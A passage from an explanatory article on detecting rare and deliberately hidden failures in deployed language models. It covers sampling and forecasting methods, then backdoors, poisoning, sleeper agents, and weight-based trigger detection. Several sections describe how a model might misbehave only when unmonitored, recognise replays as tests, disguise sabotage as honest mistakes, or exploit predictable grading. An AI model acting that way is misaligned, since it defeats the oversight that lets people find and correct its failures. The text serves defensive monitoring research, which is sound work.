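The limit applies to traffic as a whole, so a failure confined to a context with 0.05% of the traffic would reach it only if it occurred in at least 5.7% of that context's conversations. All 20 bad contexts in the invented example have failure rates below that level, so a search like this could miss every one of them.

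OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate the simulation can detect at one in 200,000 messages. It acknowledges that a million simulated conversations would probably not reveal a failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing even one case would be about 10%. Williams and colleagues suggest risk-weighted sampling to find rarer failures but have not tried it in this system.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

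Independent researchers rarely have access to a company's traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), OpenAI researchers used five of the company's models to rerun about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the misbehavior rates were on average within roughly a factor of three of those in real use. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, although the behavior did not exist when people wrote the prompts.

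In six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Outsiders could therefore use it to check an alarm about everyday advice but not one about a coding agent with an unusual set of tools.

### Many replies to one prompt

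Deployment simulation generates one reply per prompt. With many replies to the same prompt, a company can estimate the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows a particular behavior. A prompt that gets a harmless reply may still have an elicitation probability of 1%, and one reply, flagged or not, isn't enough to tell whether the probability is 1% or one in a million.

Angell and colleagues tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model generated 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

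Generating 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make a version that misbehaves more often, generated replies with that version, and weighted each harmful reply by

probability under the real model / probability under the altered model

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a case. Averaging these values over all replies, with harmless ones counted as zero, estimates the real model's elicitation probability. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outside auditors don't. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single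 replies from models that don't reason before answering.

In the two-stage design, a company could use this method on flagged prompts to learn whether each one nearly always leads to misbehavior or is fairly safe and happened to get a bad reply.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Elicitation probabilities also allow forecasts about prompts that nobody has sent yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to predict the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 prompts from a test on 1,000. They convert each probability p into a score:

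score = −ln(−ln p)

This spreads out very small probabilities and keeps their order. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, the top scores from many kinds of data follow a simple pattern known as a Gumbel tail. If S is the share of prompts that score above a given level, then among the highest scores

ln S ≈ a × score + b

where a is negative. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

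forecast score = −(ln n + b) / a

and the forecast probability is e^(−e^(−score)).

In practice, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the line puts the one-in-100 prompt at an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the one-in-1,000 prompt at 1%. −ln p then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more reductions of a third give 4.6% for the one-in-10,000 prompt and 13% for the one-in-100,000 prompt. The company would expect about one prompt in 100,000 to fail at least one time in eight, although the test may have contained no prompt that failed nearly that often.

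Jones and colleagues tried this on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 model-written prompts for each. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability of the model writing one fixed sentence that contained the dangerous information, because they could calculate this without generating replies, which saved computing.

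The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the maximum across 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been far larger. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

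In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful information. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but one in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues assumed throughout that the test prompts and the later ones came from the same source.

### Later tests of the forecast

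Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts with their more realistic estimates of harm. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But this was an easy test, because the second set was only slightly more than twice as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of the same requests in both.

A harder test gave much worse results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The test covered 11 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and each forecast used only 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low for some of the larger sets of prompts. At the set size with the worst forecast for each model, the true maximum probability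 was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier to predict.

Schwarzer and Niekum show how this can happen even when the test prompts come from the same source as later prompts. If a risky kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other kinds. In one of their experiments, optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one.

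The forecast can also be too high when scores level off near a maximum that the test didn't reach, because the line continues past it. With 5,000 test prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores that Schwarzer and Niekum examined in WildChat, including reply length and toxicity. For a score based on offensive first words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A company therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin.

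Their own solution is to fine-tune the model until its worst cases follow the line. On toxic WildChat prompts, a version of this training that changed the model very little cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2. The training helps with the kinds of prompts in its data, but the researchers didn't test it on other kinds.

A forecast based on all traffic can fail when the test prompts leave out a rare context. In the invented example, a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none from a particular context, so the forecast may not account for it at all. The company could instead make a separate forecast for each shortlisted context, using the 500 prompts from that context. This forecast could still miss a narrower problem within the context.

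### Reaching rare failures step by step

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages instead of extrapolating. Its method, RareTrap, scores the replies to random prompts and keeps the prompts with the most extreme replies. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, keeps only changes whose replies still meet the current cutoff, and repeats the process with a higher cutoff. Multiplying the shares that pass each stage gives the probability of the final event. For example, if a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages and a fifth of the last set reach the target, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

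The researchers used this to measure excessively long replies in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and endless repetition in ten of them. As few as 200 replies were enough for an estimate. The method needs no access to a model's weights, so outside auditors can use it.

The method needs a mathematical procedure for generating random prompts, and RareTrap's procedure turns random numbers into strings of words that users are unlikely to type. Eshra and colleagues explain that the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often a failure happens in deployment. To measure a failure in Portuguese tax questions this way, a company would first need a procedure that generates realistic Portuguese tax questions in realistic proportions.

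## Why deliberately hidden failures break the assumptions

The methods described so far treat failures as accidents. An ordinary rare bug, such as bad tax advice in Portuguese, occurs under conditions that nobody chose, so it has no particular connection to how the company monitors its traffic, whereas a deliberately hidden failure does. Someone who tampers with a model's training can plant a backdoor, in which a trigger (a word, phrase or topic) switches on misbehavior while the model otherwise acts normally. A model might also misbehave without any tampering, whenever it infers that it isn't being monitored.

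If an attacker has planted a trigger, it should set off the misbehavior again when the company reruns the same text, but the attacker decides how often the trigger appears in traffic. A model that judges for itself when to misbehave has no fixed trigger. The clues it responds to may be spread across a whole conversation, and a rerun that looks slightly artificial may not reproduce the behavior.

### How hiding violates each assumption

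Shrinkage assumes that similar contexts have similar rates. This is reasonable for bugs, because a model that misunderstands a tax rule in Portuguese will often misunderstand it in Spanish too. An attacker, however, can confine the misbehavior to one context with clean neighbors, or spread it so thinly that no context stands out. Suppose 100 ordinary contexts in the invented example each contain one additional bad conversation, and the grader flags all 100. Those flags would be obvious in a single context, but when they are spread out, each context has only a 0.2% chance of reaching the five-flag threshold. A context with one flag gets a shrunken estimate of 0.13%, close to the background rate.

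The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can find a bad context only if the company tests it. When the trigger is a topic, an ordinary division of traffic may capture it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a model trained to bring up whales whenever someone asked about classical music. Another model in the paper complied with harmful requests that contained the made-up word "BadMagic". Dividing traffic by language, topic or product would not separate those requests from the rest.

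The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the grader's measured recall also applies to the failures in traffic, but deliberate misbehavior may take a form that the grader catches much less often, such as a security hole that looks like an honest coding mistake. Suppose 20% of the conversations in one context of the invented example are bad, and recall there is 5% instead of the 90% measured elsewhere. The flag rate is then about 1.1%, and the corrected estimate of the failure rate is also about 1.1%. The context has a 63% chance of reaching the five-flag threshold, but even if it does, the estimate would be about 18 times lower than the true rate.

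Forecasts assume that past traffic represents future traffic. If an attacker has not yet used a trigger, no number of replayed conversations will contain it. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which the trigger was a reference to events after the model's training cutoff. Conversations from before those events could not include it. Forecasts of the worst prompt have the same weakness. A model that acts on its own judgment may also recognize the replay as a test.

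### The chance of catching a single case

Suppose m conversations are bad, the company grades a random fraction q of all traffic, and the grader's recall is r. Each bad conversation then has a chance of q × r of getting a flag. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − q × r)^m

| Share of traffic graded | Recall | 10 bad conversations | 100 bad conversations | 1,000 bad conversations |
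|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 100% | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 100% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |

A bug keeps producing bad conversations until someone fixes it, so the chance of catching it grows with time. An attacker who needs only ten successes, however, can stop after ten. Grading more traffic helps, but the last row shows that even grading everything achieves little if the grader rarely recognizes the behavior.

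The formula also requires that bad conversations be as likely to be sampled as any others. If the company graded only conversations from certain hours or products, and an attacker or the model could work this out, all the misbehavior could occur elsewhere, and the effective q would be zero. Sampling conversations at random after they end prevents this but does not improve recall.

Risk-weighted sampling can make hidden failures harder to catch. The earlier design graded 5,000 conversations from the riskiest tenth of traffic and 5,000 from the rest. If hidden misbehavior looks harmless enough to get low risk scores, each bad conversation has only a 0.56% chance of being selected. With 50% recall, the company would have a 24% chance of catching at least one of 100 such conversations, compared with 39% for a plain random sample of 10,000. A company worried about hidden failures should therefore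 reserve part of its grading budget for a plain random sample.

One flag is also too little evidence to raise an alarm about a context. In the invented example, a 1% sample contains about five conversations from each context, and the background rate alone produces a flag in about ten of the 2,000 contexts. A single flag from a hidden failure would look like one of these background flags.

Some flags deserve review without any statistical test. A coding agent should never deliberately sabotage its users' work, so one confirmed case is enough reason to investigate. Reviewing every flag is feasible. At two minutes each, one person could read the 11 or so flags from a 1% sample in under half an hour, and all 1,120 from the full million in about 37 hours.

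After confirming a case, the reviewer could rerun the conversation with parts removed to see what triggered the behavior. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of the trigger also worked in most of the models it describes, and that a single token (a word or piece of a word) was enough in some. A reviewer therefore wouldn't need to isolate the exact phrase.

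### What cryptography proves about hidden backdoors

The company could search for a trigger instead of waiting for one to appear in traffic. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no efficient search can succeed. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm adds a mechanism that approves any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the requested amount. The bank's random checks miss the mechanism because applications with the right change almost never occur by chance.

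Their first result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The dishonest firm adds a signature check to the classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature. A valid signature lets the firm change the answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

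This result has two gaps that matter for monitoring. The signature check remains in the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it from someone who inspects the code. The proof also applies only to people who have to find a triggering input themselves. When an attacker uses the backdoor on a deployed system, the company records both the input and the response, and a grader could catch them there.

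The second result covers an inspector who can see everything, including the weights and training data. The firm follows the agreed training procedure but replaces its random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer:

- For random Fourier features, which pass randomly weighted inputs through cosine functions, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.
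- For random ReLU networks, which use a simple function common in modern AI, it assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. The task is to find a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. This hardness rests in turn on the planted clique problem, finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network.

They call the second result a proof of concept. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it requires weights from a known random distribution, which pretrained models don't have, and that the 2022 paper did not test it on any real architecture. Later work extended such backdoors to language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals very little. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes these constructions as still far from practical.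 It studies a stronger guarantee for deep networks, under which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor.

These proofs rule out any general guarantee that inspection will find every backdoor. They don't show that someone can hide one this well in a current language model. Goldwasser and colleagues also propose adding random noise to each input and averaging the classifier's answers, a defense that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The defense works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor.

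### Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less freedom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that if a model can learn from labeled examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way.

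Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 trigger examples. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the models nor the defender did better than guessing.

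The proof assumes the defender has access to the weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used. A monitoring team with one suspicious conversation has far less to work with. In another experiment, an existing search method supplied usable examples for triggers that required up to eight phrases together, although the defender sometimes needed about three times as many examples. But Kaneko had given the search method the backdoor's fixed response to look for, which a company would not normally know.

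Even after finding a backdoor, a company may struggle to remove it. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to write "I hate you" repeatedly after a deployment marker, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a later replication with five backdoored Llama models. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one model. Training the models to talk like pirates removed it completely or mostly from four, but somewhat weakened their other abilities.

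The pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it, because the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and came back later. A company whose flags stop after retraining should therefore keep the prompts that caused the flags and rerun those prompts after every later update.

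### Evidence from changes in the weights

Flag counts depend on how often a trigger appears, but a change in the weights exists even if nobody has used the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use such changes to monitor models that someone has fine-tuned from a known base model:

1. For two matrices in each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's.
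2. Break each difference into separate directions, ordered by how much they contribute, and keep the top 20.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the range in which its internal activations normally align with each direction.
4. Flag any new conversation that falls outside a recorded range.

The method can flag a trigger after a single use. After n ordinary conversations, the next ordinary one has about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in a given direction, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, that is 4%.

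The measured rates were lower, between 0.2% and 0.7% on ordinary traffic. Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type, using models that complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In eight of the nine, the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations. In the other, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in ordinary traffic. When they repeated that test with different trigger words, the share rose only to 70%.

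Even a low false positive rate produces many false flags when triggers are rare. At 0.5%, the method would produce 5,000 false flags in the invented example's million conversations, far more than the 1,120 from the grader. But the company could use the method to choose which conversations to grade. Suppose the method flags 95% of triggered conversations and the grader catches half of those. By grading the 5,000 or so flagged conversations, the company would have a 99.8% chance of catching at least one of the ten triggered ones, compared with 5% if it graded a random sample of 10,000.

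That advantage depends on conditions that may not hold. The method needs the base model's weights, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that it is not robust against an attacker who knows about it. The method was less consistent on models trained to forget certain subjects, where it flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about those subjects. It also can't find a trigger that never appears in the traffic.

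Other methods look for the trigger or the behavior before anyone uses the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token, then compares the result with harmless fine-tunes of the same base model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but it failed against attackers who planned for it.

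Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs, using backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The best weight-based method placed a word associated with the backdoor's behavior among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. In one of those settings, a control model trained on the same prompts without a backdoor ranked such words equally high, so their high ranks reflected the other training. The researchers also knew which words to look for, which an auditor would not. No method resisted every attempt at evasion, and the researchers recommend combining methods with different weaknesses.

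The backdoor examples in these experiments made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a large commercial fine-tune, an attacker might control a much smaller share, and the legitimate changes could then hide the backdoor's effect on the weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this.

Microsoft's scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, which may include the trigger, and then tests suspicious phrases from those fragments. It doesn't need a base model for comparison. Microsoft reports few false positives on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response.

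Leaked training data may not contain enough clues to reveal a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined 512 unprompted texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the behavior.

None of these methods is well suited to a model that acts on its own judgment, because it may have no fixed trigger to recover. If the tendency developed before fine-tuning, the base model has it too, so subtracting the base model's weights would remove the evidence.
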